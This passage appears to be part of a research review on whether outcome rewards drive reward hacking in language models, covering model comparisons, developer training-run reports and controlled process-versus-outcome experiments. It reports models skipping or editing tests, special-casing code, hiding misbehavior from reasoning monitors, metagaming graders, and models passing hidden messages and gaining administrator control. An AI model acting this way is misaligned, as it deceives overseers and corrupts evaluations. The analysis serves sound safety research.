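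Both May 2026 studies use V3 as the less-trained sibling. R1-Zero's exploit rate is 23 times V3's on Thaman's benchmark, while R1's is only 1.56 times V3's in the eight settings. The tests differ, so the ratios aren't directly comparable. R1 also had fine-tuning and preference training that R1-Zero lacked, and it scores 83.3 on IFEval, close to V3's score. If that training suppresses hacking, it would explain some of the difference between the two results.

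#### The OLMo 3 pair

The OLMo pair has the clearest lineage because the later model started from the earlier one. *Olmo 3* (2025) lists three stages of training after pretraining. The first is supervised fine-tuning on written reasoning. The second is direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains the model on pairs of responses to make the better one more likely relative to the worse one. The third is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which are based on results that a program can check.

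The earlier OLMo model in this pair had only been fine-tuned, but Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues note that it was trained on text written by QwQ-32B and R1, which both had extensive outcome-based training. If a habit of exploiting graders can pass through such text, the earlier model already had some of it, and the 32% increase understates the effect of outcome rewards. However, the later model had preference training as well as reinforcement learning, and some of the increase may come from the preference training. Testing the model between those two stages would separate their effects.

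#### When a model is too weak to cheat

Exploit rates rose by 301% on average in the coding settings and by 43% in the others. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues offer two explanations. The models may have practiced similar hacks during training, much of which used coding problems, or they may have generalized from honest reasoning.

Their own observations suggest a further reason. The earlier models had more trouble making progress in complicated settings such as data entry, and a model that gets stuck before it reaches the exploit cannot cheat. In the programming settings, a model counts as gaming only if its program passes every test, including the wrong one, so failing at the honest part of the problem can also keep its exploit rate low. Suppose that a model hacks in 20% of the episodes in which it can, and that training raises the share of such episodes from 15% to 60%. Its exploit rate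 goes from 3% to 12%, an increase of 300%, although it is no more inclined to cheat than before. (These are invented numbers.)

#### Reasoning for longer

Reasoning models write more before they act, which could itself change how often they cheat. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues tested this by varying the reasoning effort of six models. For the Claude models and Gemini 2.5 Pro, they compared limits of 2,480 and 16,000 tokens. Overall, all six models exploited more at high effort than at low effort, but the error bars overlapped for three. Every model also exploited less at high effort in at least one setting. The two Claude models had their highest or joint-highest exploitation rates with reasoning switched off.

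More reasoning at test time therefore seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between the pairs. But the evidence is indirect, because letting a trained reasoning model reason for longer is different from making an ordinary model reason.

### What each comparison holds fixed

The comparisons in the two studies control for very different things.

| Comparison | Held fixed | What differs |
|---|---|---|
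| Thaman's 13 models | Tasks, tools, prompt | Developer, pretraining, size, all later training |
| V3 and R1-Zero | Pretraining, architecture, tasks | Amount of reinforcement learning, its tasks, fine-tuning, instruction training |
| V3 and R1 | Pretraining, architecture, tasks | Fine-tuning data, number and order of stages, amount of reinforcement learning |
| Mistral and Qwen pairs | Starting model, tasks | Reasoning training, with its data and compute |
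| OLMo pair | Pretraining, fine-tuning, tasks | Preference training and reinforcement learning together |
| Low and high reasoning effort | The trained model, tasks | Length of reasoning |
| Standard and harder tasks | The trained model, available exploits | Amount of honest work needed |
| Ordinary and hardened sandbox | The trained model, tasks | Available exploits |

The last three rows come closest to controlled experiments, because the researchers changed one condition and kept the model the same. They show how much exploit rates can vary for reasons unrelated to training.

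Thaman's harder task variants have more data, tighter limits and more hidden checks. He kept the available exploits the same, but honest solutions took a median of 23 tool calls instead of 12. Every model's exploit rate went up. V3's rose from 0.6% to 3.9%, which is Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate on the standard tasks. Anyone who tested one model on hard tasks and another on easy ones could mistake the effect of difficulty for an effect of training.

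Task difficulty also changes the apparent effect of R1-Zero's extra reinforcement learning. On the standard tasks, R1-Zero's exploit rate is 23 times V3's, a gap of 13.3 percentage points. On the harder variants, the ratio falls to less than 6, but the gap grows to 18.4 points.

Chains of tasks show a similar pattern. Exploit rates are low in chains of one or two steps, rise moderately at three and four, and jump at five. Thaman attributes the jump to the fifth step in each family, which is the first that the grader checks against data or limits the model cannot test itself. The five-step chains therefore differ from shorter ones in how they are graded as well as in length.

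To test how opportunity affects cheating, Thaman hardened the sandbox. He moved the grader's files out of reach, checked intermediate steps, randomized intermediate outputs and made the grader reject malformed answers. Averaged over all models and tasks, the exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the share of tasks solved barely changed, from 83.2% to 82.8%. The changes gave the models fewer ways to cheat without making them less inclined to do so. Most developers and evaluators could make such changes without retraining a model.

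Instructions have a less predictable effect. When Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues told models not to use the specific exploit in each setting, exploit rates fell for every model except Claude 3.7 Sonnet, whose rate was already low. METR found that asking o3 not to cheat on one optimization task made almost no difference to how often it cheated.

### One training run per model

Both studies report confidence intervals, and Thaman's intervals for V3 and R1-Zero are far apart. The intervals in both studies measure only how much the exploit rate might change if the same trained model attempted more episodes. Each model comes from a single training run, so the data contain no information about how much the rate might change if DeepSeek trained R1-Zero again with a different random seed.

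Random variation between training runs could matter a great deal if hacking depends on whether a model happens to discover an exploit early. Running more test episodes doesn't solve this problem, because an evaluator with 10,000 episodes per model could be nearly certain that R1-Zero hacks more than V3 and still have only one example of each kind of training.

The same caution applies to Thaman's calculation that, if the four task families were independent, the chance of all four gaps arising by luck would be below 1 in 100,000. All four gaps come from the same two models, so if R1-Zero's training run happened to produce an unusually hack-prone model, that tendency would probably show in every family.

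In some of Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues' settings, the intervals account for even less of the uncertainty. Each result in the sales setting comes from running one prompt 100 times, so the interval applies only to how a model responds to those particular emails. A different set of emails might give a different rate.

### More reinforcement learning or a different reward

These studies compare a model that had a lot of mostly outcome-based reinforcement learning with one that had less or none. None of the pairs includes a model trained on process rewards. Even if the extra reinforcement learning caused the entire increase in misbehavior, training with process rewards for just as long might have caused as much.

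DeepSeek's reasons for choosing its rewards show why it is hard to find two released models that differ only in whether training rewarded steps or answers. *DeepSeek-R1* explains that the company avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks, "whether outcome-based or process-based", because it had found them prone to hacking in large-scale training. This reason concerns the kind of grader, not whether it scores steps or answers. If a program that checks answers is harder to fool than a learned model that judges steps, replacing the program with the model could increase hacking.

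R1's training was not purely outcome-based either. DeepSeek added a reward for the proportion of R1's written reasoning that was in the intended language, and a safety reward model that evaluated the reasoning as well as the answer. Neither scored individual steps, but both rewarded properties of the reasoning itself. R1-Zero's training did this only through its format requirement.

Models can learn to exploit a proxy without reinforcement learning. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, describes a medical model trained by supervised learning to detect pneumonia in X-rays. It learned to recognize which hospital a scan came from, because some hospitals had more pneumonia patients, and it did much worse on unfamiliar scans. Outcome rewards therefore don't explain all proxy-seeking behavior, although the X-ray model did not plan its shortcut the way a reasoning model can.

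### The same direction across developers

The best argument for blaming reinforcement learning is that the results agree across companies. Thaman finds that at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, the models that rely more on reasoning training hack more. The other study finds the same pattern for Mistral, Alibaba's Qwen and OLMo. If reasoning training had no effect and each developer's result were a coin flip, the chance that all seven would show more hacking would be 1 in 128. An oddity in one company's data or software can't explain this agreement.

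However, a coin flip is the wrong comparison if another factor also differs in the same direction in every comparison. Developers build reasoning models to be more capable, and in Thaman's data the reasoning-leaning models from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek all solve more tasks than their counterparts. If greater capability raises exploit rates, those three companies' results would agree whatever reward they had used. The seven results also aren't fully independent, because the OLMo models were trained on text from the Qwen and DeepSeek models. Thaman claims only that the agreement is hard to attribute to one company's training methods.

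It is unclear whether capability raises exploit rates. Rogero, writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found mixed results. The software company Cursor reported that more capable models generally hack more, with GPT models as an exception. ImpossibleBench, which gives models coding tests that they cannot pass honestly, found the same trend, with Claude models as the exception. SpecBench, which tests models on long coding tasks, found the opposite trend. A more capable model can find more exploits, but it can also solve more tasks honestly and so has less need of them. Which effect is larger depends on the test, so correcting for capability could either shrink or enlarge the apparent effect of the reward.

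Thaman presents OpenAI's exploit rates as rising steadily from GPT-4o through o1, o3-mini and o4-mini to o3. However, he lists the four reasoning models in order of exploit rate and gives no independent measure of how much reinforcement learning each model had. The contrast between GPT-4o and the reasoning models is informative, but the order of the reasoning models is not evidence that more reinforcement learning leads to more hacking.

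#### The Claude models

Anthropic's models are the hardest test of the argument. Thaman's comparison uses Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which has a hacking rate of 3.9%, to represent reasoning-leaning training, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which has a rate of 0%, to represent broader training in safety and helpfulness. The comparison's one real strength is that Sonnet 4.5 solves slightly more tasks than 3.7 Sonnet, so greater capability does not explain why 3.7 Sonnet hacks more.

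Sonnet 4.5 is the later model, which weakens this comparison. In order of release, the exploit rates for Anthropic's models are 0.6% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, 3.9% for 3.7 Sonnet, and 0% for Sonnet 4.5. If Sonnet 4.5 had at least as much reinforcement learning as 3.7 Sonnet, which is plausible for a later and stronger model, Anthropic's result disagrees with those of the other three companies in Thaman's comparison. Coin flips would produce at least three-out-of-four agreement 31% of the time.

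The low hacking rates of the Claude 4.5 models also suggest that reinforcement learning, which Thaman describes as one component of their training, need not lead to frequent hacking. Anthropic may have used graders that were harder to exploit, penalized hacks, or added other training that suppressed hacking. These explanations have different implications for the choice between outcome and process rewards, and comparing released models can't determine which is correct.

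The low rates also don't hold on every test. With no exploits in about 275 observations, the true rate on the standard tasks could still be as high as 1.3%, and the two models hacked in 1.8% and 1.2% of episodes on the harder variants. Rogero reports a much higher rate for a later model, Claude Opus 4.6, which METR found tried to hack in about 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of a test called MirrorCode. The tests differ as well as the models, so the higher rate doesn't show that Anthropic's training got worse between model versions.

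#### Newer models

Evaluations from the summer of 2026 also found a lot of cheating. In June, Cursor used another model to review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 Max at SWE-bench Pro, a test of software repairs. According to Rogero, the reviewing model judged that Opus had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. The same month, METR reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on METR's main set of software tasks than any other public model tested with the same setup. On one task, Sol used its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests.

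These figures describe widely used models, but they are even less useful for attribution than the May 2026 pairs. None of the models is compared with a sibling that was trained differently, and each figure is based on a different definition of cheating. For example, Cursor's figure is a share of successful attempts, while METR's figure for Opus 4.6 is a share of all attempts and counts failed hacks.

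Lower rates of misbehavior in future models would also be hard to interpret. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* quotes METR's view that the openness of Sol's misbehavior is somewhat reassuring, because more serious problems would probably be noticed too. If later models misbehaved much less, METR would worry that they had learned to evade detection. Thaman's rules catch only the kinds of exploit he anticipated, and he treats his rates as lower bounds. If one kind of training makes exploits harder to notice, comparing exploit rates will make that training look safer than it is.

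## Reports from inside training runs

Models earn no training reward for their scores on METR's tests. METR therefore treats cheating there as indirect evidence that a model learned to cheat during training, where cheating was rewarded. AI developers can observe training directly. They know which reward they applied, and they can measure a behavior at many points in one run, so differences in architecture and pretraining can't explain changes in that behavior. OpenAI has published three accounts of this kind, and Anthropic has published one.

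### Loopholes in coding tests

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, gives the most detailed account. OpenAI was training what was then its most advanced reasoning model to add features to software so that every unit test passed. (A unit test checks one small piece of a program.) The model learned two ways around the tests. A bug in the training environment let it exit before all of them had run, and it could also raise an error that made the testing software skip them. These hacks spread to nearly every environment in the run.

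GPT-4o monitored the model's reasoning and actions for cheating. It detected the early exit at about the same time as the researchers did, and the skipped tests before they did. After the team patched the bugs, the rate of each hack fell steeply.

The fall in hacking is the most informative part of the account, because it happened after OpenAI fixed the bugs but while it still used tests to measure success. A gradual gain in skill can't easily explain such a sudden change. Baker and colleagues counted the two hacks by searching for their characteristic text. That search could also match attempts that no longer worked, so the model probably stopped trying the hacks.

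The monitor also caught exploits that worked on only some problems, such as decompiling leftover files that contained the reference solution. In a separate run, a less advanced model could edit the tests, although its prompt told it not to. Baker and colleagues counted an attempt as cheating if it passed every test but failed at least one after they undid its changes to the tests. The cheating rate rose steadily during training.

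Cheating of this kind can persist in a released model. In its system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a safety report published with the model, Anthropic reports that the model sometimes special-cased tests. It wrote code that simply returned the values the tests expected, usually after several attempts at a general solution had failed. User testing missed the behavior, but automated classifiers found it in training transcripts, and Anthropic partly fixed it before release. Anthropic attributes the behavior to reward hacking during reinforcement learning. Anthropic could see the evidence for this, but the system card doesn't show how the rate of special-casing changed over the run, so readers can't check how closely it followed the reward.

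While training the Claude 4 models, Anthropic fixed vulnerable environments, made the instructions more consistent with the reward, made the reward harder to exploit and improved its monitoring. In one training environment, the hacking rate was 54% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 15% for Claude Opus 4 and 13% for Claude Sonnet 4. One would expect this drop if rewarded hacks had caused the problem. But Anthropic changed too much at once to isolate any single cause, and the models may differ in other ways.

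Another of Anthropic's comparisons probably exaggerates the improvement. On a set of hard coding problems, the hacking rate fell from 44% to 9% for Opus 4 and 4% for Sonnet 4, but Anthropic had picked problems on which 3.7 Sonnet tended to hack. A new model that hacked just as often overall, but on different problems, would also have had a lower hacking rate on this set.

### A reward for goblins

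The flaw can also be in a learned reward model rather than a test. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the company's models' habit of mentioning goblins, gremlins and other creatures to a reward meant to encourage a "Nerdy" personality. ChatGPT users could select this personality, which accounted for 2.5% of all responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins. Rogero describes the reward as coming from a reward model, so the flaw was in how that model scored style.

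OpenAI compared outputs for the same task with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, the Nerdy reward tended to score the outputs containing either word higher. This comparison holds the task fixed but not the rest of the response. A response that mentions a goblin may also be more playful in other ways, and the reward was supposed to favor playfulness. Replacing only that word and scoring the response again would show how much the word itself mattered.

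OpenAI applied the reward only when the prompt asked for the Nerdy personality, but mentions of creatures rose by nearly the same proportion without that prompt. OpenAI later found many such mentions in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, and it thinks that reusing model outputs as training data reinforced the habit. GPT-5.5 never launched with the Nerdy personality but still mentioned goblins and gremlins more than GPT-5.4 did. However, GPT-5.5 started training before OpenAI had found the cause, so this isn't clear evidence that the habit outlived its reward.

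### Reasoning about the grader

Training can also change what a model reasons about. In March 2026, OpenAI described a stretch of o3's reinforcement learning that targeted capabilities and preceded any safety training. o3 increasingly reasoned about how someone might be scoring or monitoring its work, beyond anything in the scenario it was given. OpenAI calls such reasoning "metagaming". The share of responses to alignment tests in which o3 mentioned that it might be in such a test rose from 2% to 20.6%, although this stretch of training included no alignment tasks.

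OpenAI also found that, in one test, metagaming rose while the length of o3's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning doesn't explain why o3 mentioned graders more often. o3 also didn't get significantly better at telling tests from real use when asked afterward, which OpenAI says may mean that the model's propensity changed rather than its capability.

Later training, including safety training, had mixed effects on metagaming. On an impossible coding task, it barely fell, from 62.1% late in the capabilities training to 58.3% in the released model. In a test of deliberate underperformance, it rose from 23.5% to 54.5%. In a test that tempts the model to falsify logs, it fell from 54.9% to 2.7%, but OpenAI can't yet tell whether o3 stopped reasoning this way or only stopped writing it down.

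In a follow-up, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's beliefs about the grader affect what it does. They took several checkpoints from a capabilities-focused o3 run and fine-tuned two copies of each. One copy was trained on invented documents in which graders prefer one coding style and another authority, such as the user, prefers the opposite, and the other on documents with the preferences reversed. Later checkpoints tended to follow the grader's preference more than earlier ones did. This is a controlled experiment on beliefs, but all the checkpoints come from one run, so it can't show whether a different training reward would have weakened this tendency.

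Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward-seeking from reward hacking. A model can skip difficult tests out of habit without reasoning about a grader, and a reward-seeking model can behave well as long as its grader rewards good behavior. Successful reward hacking remained very rare across all environments in the stretch of training that OpenAI studied, so the rise in metagaming isn't evidence that o3 was being rewarded for hacks.

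### What a rising curve supports

The argument from observed training has four steps: a loophole existed, exploiting it increased reward, the model exploited it more often as training went on, and the model kept exploiting it afterward. The four accounts support some of these steps better than others.

| Account | Loophole | Did using it pay? | Did it rise in training? | Did it persist? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
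| OpenAI's coding run | Code could avoid the tests | Yes | Yes | Fell after the patches |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Special-cased code could pass tests | Yes, according to Anthropic | No curve published | Yes, at a reduced rate |
| Goblins | Reward favored creature words | Yes, in most datasets | Yes | Yes, but the reward may have continued |
| o3's metagaming | None identified | Not shown | Yes | In some tests |

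METR has seen a possible sign that reward hacking persists after training. In a task involving programming-contest problems, the model often wrote code to read the answers as if it had access to them, but there were no answers to read. METR counted this as reward hacking because hacking in training might have instilled the behavior.

Together, the accounts support the claim that rewarding a hack makes it more common. Rogero calls a version of this claim "almost tautologically true". The accounts also indicate that the effect is large enough to matter in commercial training runs, and that a rewarded habit can spread to situations where nobody rewarded it.

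The claim that outcome rewards cause hacking requires more evidence. OpenAI's coding run shows what happens with an outcome reward and a loophole. With $Y_s$ again standing for the exploit rate after training from the same checkpoint, two other quantities are missing:

$$Y_s(\text{outcome reward, no loophole})\quad\text{and}\quad Y_s(\text{process reward, same loophole}).$$

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the exploit rate under the outcome reward is 40% with the loophole and 2% without it. The loophole then accounts for nearly all of the hacking under that reward. The remaining run keeps the loophole but has a grader score the steps, which tests whether a process reward would have helped. If the rate is still 40%, because the grader approves of skipping tests, changing the kind of reward does not reduce hacking. If the rate falls to 3%, changing the reward works about as well as closing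 the loophole.

OpenAI's patches removed the loophole partway through a run, so they give an estimate of the first missing quantity. The estimate is rough because the model had already learned the hacks and could still have used other loopholes. Experiments that open and close a loophole on purpose can measure the quantity better. None of the four accounts includes a run in which approval of steps replaced the tests.

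Developers also choose which runs to write about. They are unlikely to devote a blog post to a run with outcome rewards in which nothing odd happened, so we can't use these cases to estimate how often outcome rewards lead to hacking.

### Faulty graders and outcome-based graders

A grader is faulty if it gives high scores to work that its designers would reject, whether it scores results or steps. OpenAI's coding tests were both faulty and outcome-based. The Nerdy reward was also faulty, but it judged style, not whether the model had achieved a result. After the patches, the coding tests were still outcome-based but no longer had the two faults that the model had exploited.

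METR expects something like hacking in any kind of reinforcement learning, even when no program computes the reward, because a model can learn to convince a judge instead of doing what the user wants.

The distinction matters to a developer deciding what to fix. The developer can repair faulty tests and keep training on results, as OpenAI did, but repairs will not be enough if checking results is itself the problem.

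### Why outcome checks tend to have gaps

People who blame outcome rewards can accept this distinction but argue that it makes little difference in practice. A check on the result of a long task covers only a small part of what the model did. Tests include a finite number of inputs, and a model that can edit files and run commands may be able to interfere with the tests.

Training can also expose gaps through far more attempts than any human reviewer could make. R1-Zero's training involved 5.3 million scored responses, so an exploit that appeared by chance once in every 100,000 would have come up about 53 times, even before reinforcement made it more frequent. If many environments share testing software, one bug can affect most of a run.

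Developers' experience supports this reply. Baker and colleagues report anecdotally that models found more complex and harder-to-detect hacks as OpenAI scaled up reinforcement learning. Anthropic wrote in 2026 that reducing reward hacking becomes harder as models advance. Qi, Wright and colleagues, who trained a reward-hacking version of Claude Opus, expect the same. They add that hacking is very hard to eliminate from large training runs.

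Patching one exploit may also lead a model to another. According to Rogero, OpenAI's models exploited an internal software management system for more than two months, passing messages to each other at first and later operating with administrator control. OpenAI discovered this after a crash in July 2026, patched the vulnerabilities and continued training. Days later, the models found a new way to communicate through the same system. Baker and colleagues also raise the possibility that patching only the hacks a monitor flags leaves less visible ones to be reinforced, but they have found no evidence of this so far.

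If choosing an outcome reward for long tasks reliably leads to gaps in the tests, those gaps are a mediator, and the hacking they allow is part of the total effect of that choice, even if a perfect test would have caused no hacking. The comparison must likewise judge process rewards using the step graders that developers can actually build, including their faults.

### Would approving steps help?

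Many hacks are easy to recognize from the steps that lead to them. In OpenAI's coding run, the monitor that read the model's reasoning and actions caught 95% of instances of the two test-avoiding hacks, compared with 60% for a monitor that saw only the actions and outputs. A step grader with access to the reasoning might therefore have given no reward to nearly all of these hacks. Baker and colleagues note that earlier research generally credits process-based supervision with safety benefits, and that the research organization Ought has called it "safety by construction".

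However, the model in that run got no reward for fooling the monitor. Baker and colleagues also trained a less advanced model, rewarding it only when it passed the tests without triggering a monitor of its reasoning. This model produced more honest solutions and hacked less than one trained on the tests alone, but it still hacked at a significant rate, and the monitor eventually caught almost none of its hacks. The model would write harmless-looking reasoning and then edit a test to make it pass. *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), OpenAI's summary of the work, concludes that penalizing "bad thoughts" does not stop most misbehavior.

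Baker and colleagues call this penalty a form of process-based supervision, and they recommend keeping some outcome-based supervision so that models can reason freely. However, the experiment is a weak test of step approval. The reward still depended on passing the tests, so a hack earned reward whenever the reasoning looked innocent. The monitor also couldn't see the model's actions, and it is much harder to hide an edited test from a grader that can see them.

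If approval of steps replaced the tests entirely, an exploit would be rewarded only if the grader approved its steps. A grader that understood the code would probably reject a command to exit before the tests had run. It could still approve steps that only look good, and faults in a learned judge can be hard to find. For example, OpenAI clearly saw the rise in goblins in November 2025, but it identified the reward behind them only after a further increase with GPT-5.4.

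## Controlled comparisons of process and outcome rewards

The experiments that come closest to changing only the reward use mathematics problems, because a program can check the answers and people can grade the steps. Most of these experiments count wrong or unjustified steps, and few count anything a developer would call cheating.

### Outcome training from two starting points

Uesato and colleagues made the first direct comparison in 2022, using versions of one 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. Their main measure of reasoning was trace error, the share of correctly answered problems whose written solution contains at least one wrong step. An automatic check of the answer would miss all of these errors.

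Some of the errors are trivial. One solution correctly found that Tyrion uses 12 face masks in two days, but its reasoning included the phrase "Tyrion goes out 6 face masks every day". An annotator marked another solution as incorrect because of a blank line, although the research team thought the solution was correct.

In the purest outcome arm, the model started with only five worked examples in its prompt. It wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and the researchers trained it over several rounds to imitate the ones that reached the right answer. Its trace error was 12.4%, which the researchers contrast with 3.8% for a process-based model that had learned to imitate first human-written solutions and then steps that a PRM had picked.

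These two models differ in both their starting point and their reward. The table gives the trace error for each combination, with the range between a strict and a lenient count in parentheses. In every case, the model generated 96 solutions to each test problem, and a reward model helped select one.

| Starting point | Trained on final answers | Trained with an ORM | Trained with a PRM |
|---|---|---|---|
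| Five examples in the prompt | 12.4% (2.1–22.8) | 5.5% (2.6–8.4) | Not tried |
| Model tuned on human solutions | 3.7% (0.5–6.9) | 3.4% (0.0–6.8) | 3.8% (0.5–7.1) |

When training on final answers starts from the model tuned on human solutions, the trace error is 3.7%, about the same as with the PRM. The paper's summary leaves out this result and gives 12.4% as the lowest trace error of any model trained directly on final answers. Changing the starting model while keeping the same outcome reward is enough to remove the headline gap in trace error.

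The two rows also differ in how the model was trained. It imitated all of its correct solutions when training from the five-example start, but only one per problem when training from the tuned start, where it also kept solutions from earlier rounds in its training set. The starting point probably explains much of the gap, but these differences make it impossible to tell exactly how much.

Uesato and colleagues count fine-tuning on human solutions as process-based, because the model learns every step from a person. A defender of process supervision could fairly credit it for the 3.7% model's clean reasoning. However, the model received this supervision as examples to copy, not as a reward for good steps. The result supports showing a model good solutions before outcome training, but it doesn't show that replacing the outcome reward would have helped.

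The reward does seem to matter for the model that started from five examples. Its trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when an ORM replaced the answer check. The researchers suggest this happened because the ORM's scores tracked correct steps, giving the model something like process feedback without step labels. They didn't train a model from the same start with a PRM, so it is unknown whether step labels would have lowered the error further.

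#### How much depends on the raters

The strict count includes an error only if both raters saw one, and the lenient count includes it if either did. The raters agreed on 87% of solutions, but most solutions were fine, so two careless raters would also have agreed often. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was only 0.34.

Each figure comes from about 200 solutions. By the strict count, the 12.4% model made errors in about four of them and the 3.8% model in about one. Those two models rank in the same order under both counts, but the benefit of the ORM disappears under the strict count, where replacing the answer check with an ORM slightly raised the trace error, from 2.1% to 2.6%.

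Selection at test time affected trace error more than most of the training did. The model tuned on human solutions alone had a trace error of 11.4% when the researchers took a majority vote among its 96 answers, and 4.4% when they used an ORM to help choose. Adding outcome training raised the majority-vote error to 12.1% and lowered the error with the ORM to 3.7%. These changes are small and go in opposite directions, so neither is good evidence that outcome training damaged the reasoning of a model that already had good examples.

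Uesato and colleagues had step labels for only 1,560 solutions, so they initialized the PRM with the ORM's parameters before training it on those labels. This shared training may explain some of the similarity between the two arms.

### The same solutions with three kinds of label

A year later, OpenAI's *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) removed several of these differences by comparing only the reward models. It kept the generator, the model that wrote the solutions, fixed. Each reward model picked one of many solutions to each problem and was scored by the share of problems for which its pick had the right answer.

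The large-scale comparison in "Let's Verify Step by Step" used reward models built from GPT-4 and a difficult set of math problems called MATH. People labeled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to train the process reward model (PRM). Choosing from 1,860 solutions per problem, the PRM picked a correct one for 78.2% of problems, well ahead of the outcome reward model (ORM).

But the two reward models were trained on different data. To make the most of the labelers' time, the team mostly showed them wrong solutions that the latest PRM rated highly, and only about 14% of the labeled solutions reached the right answer. The ORM was trained on 100 randomly sampled solutions per problem, a set about ten times as large that shared no solutions with the PRM's. The PRM might have done better because its training data contained more instructive mistakes. The ORM also had some misleading labels,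 because the answer check marks a solution correct even when it reaches the right answer through bad reasoning.

Lightman and colleagues then ran a smaller comparison designed to remove both problems. They used the large PRM in place of human labelers and trained small reward models on identical sets of solutions, intending only the labels to differ.

| Label | What it records | Accuracy of the resulting reward model |
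|---|---|---|
| Step labels from the large PRM | Which steps are correct, up to the first mistake | Highest |
| Outcome labels from the large PRM | Whether all the steps are correct | Middle |
| Answer check | Whether the final answer is correct | Lowest |

Step labels did best at every dataset size, from 1 to 200 solutions per problem. The team trained with three seeds and reported the average and the spread, so this result doesn't depend on a single lucky run.

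The outcome labels from the large PRM let this design separate two effects that a comparison of only step labels and an answer check would mix together. These outcome labels don't reward bad reasoning that happens to reach the right answer, but they also don't show where a mistake is. Their advantage over the answer check measures the harm done by misleading labels, and the further advantage of step labels measures the value of knowing where the first mistake occurred.

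The ORMs and PRMs differed in more than the kind of label. An ORM's score was its prediction at the end of the solution, while a PRM's score was the product of its probabilities for all the steps. The paper's appendices also describe one pass through the data for ORMs and two for PRMs. The large PRM that supplied the labels had itself learned from step labels, so its mistakes carried over into the training data. None of this seems likely to reverse the ordering.

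A bigger limitation is that Lightman and colleagues deliberately trained no generator by reinforcement learning. Their results concern how well a reward model recognizes good solutions, not what another model learns by training against it. Choosing the best of $N$ solutions can make any particular solution at most $N$ times as likely as before. If the generator writes some exploit once in a million attempts, choosing among 1,860 solutions selects it less than 0.2% of the time, even if the reward model gives it the highest score. Reinforcement learning has no such limit, because it can keep reinforcing the exploit until nearly every solution contains it.

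Even under this limited pressure, the ORM's accuracy on the easiest fifth of the problems fell slightly as the number of solutions grew, because a larger pool contained more wrong solutions that the ORM scored highly. The PRM's accuracy held up. In the training runs, however, PRMs were not more robust than ORMs.

### Swapping the reward in a training run

*Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards* (2025) is the closest thing to a direct comparison in reinforcement learning. Mang, Chen and colleagues trained a 4-billion-parameter base model twice, with the same problems and settings. One run gave a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. In the other, a learned reward model scored the whole solution from 0 to 10 against a rubric written for that problem.

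They then looked for solutions that reached the right answer through unsound reasoning and sorted the flaws into types. These four changed as follows.

| Flaw in a solution with the right answer | Outcome reward | Rubric reward |
|---|---|---|
| Miracle step: the right result appears with no valid derivation | 175 | 50 |
| Skipped condition, such as dividing by $x$ without ruling out zero | 232 | 113 |
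| Unproven assumption that happens to hold | 213 | 167 |
| Error that doesn't affect the answer | 67 | 118 |

Miracle steps are the flaw most like reward hacking. When the researchers made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely guesses for 83% of the problems with miracle steps, compared with 63% for problems with other flaws. This suggests that the model often recalled an answer and wrote a derivation around it, although the evidence is only correlational. An outcome reward gives such a solution the same score as one that actually derives the answer. If a guessed answer with fabricated reasoning counts as a hack, the fall from 175 to 50 is evidence that a process reward can reduce one kind of reward hacking.

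Mang and colleagues attribute the rise in harmless errors to longer, more detailed solutions, which leave more room for mistakes, so the rise is less worrying than it looks. The rise also shows why a single count of step-level errors can mislead, since a model can make more small mistakes while inventing fewer answers.

The two runs differ in more than whether the reward depended on reasoning. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the rubrics and scored the examples from which the reward model learned. The rubric run therefore drew indirectly on a much stronger model's judgments, while the outcome run used only the answers. The researchers acknowledge this confound and estimate that a control in which Gemini scored the steps directly, without rubrics, would need about 200 calls per problem instead of one.

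Gemini also judged which solutions were flawed. Human annotators checked its verdicts and found no bias toward the rubric-trained model, which makes it less likely that the improvement only reflects biases shared by the teacher and the judge. Both runs lasted only 200 training steps, and some process rewards fail later than that.

### Needless steps that earn reward

A PRM that is good at choosing solutions can be a bad training reward. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on mathematics problems with a reward for correct answers. They then tried adding a second reward, from either an ORM or a PRM.

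| Reward | Accuracy on MATH (%) |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 24.9 |
| Correct answer | 30.6 |
| Correct answer, plus an ORM's score for the solution | 30.6 |
| Correct answer, plus the sum of a PRM's step scores | 11.2 |
| Correct answer, plus the same PRM's scores with a bounded sum | 31.4 |

With the summed PRM scores, accuracy fell to 11.2% after the first of five passes through the data. The model padded its solutions with short steps that didn't advance them, and eventually with single words and emoji. One solution earned a total of about 146, although its first five steps contributed less than 5. The PRM scored filler steps such as "ready" and "nothing" at only 0.12 or 0.13, but the model could still raise the total by adding many of them.

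Gao and colleagues stopped this without retraining the PRM. One fix, Clip, subtracts a threshold from every step score and caps the result at zero, so a step can lose reward but never gain it. The other, Delta, subtracts from each step's score the score of the next step. Write $r_k$ for the PRM's score for step $k$ of a solution with $K$ steps. The last step gets no process reward, and the one before it keeps its full score $r_{K-1}$. From step $k$ onward, the process rewards then add up to

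$$(r_k-r_{k+1})+(r_{k+1}-r_{k+2})+\dots+r_{K-1}=r_k.$$

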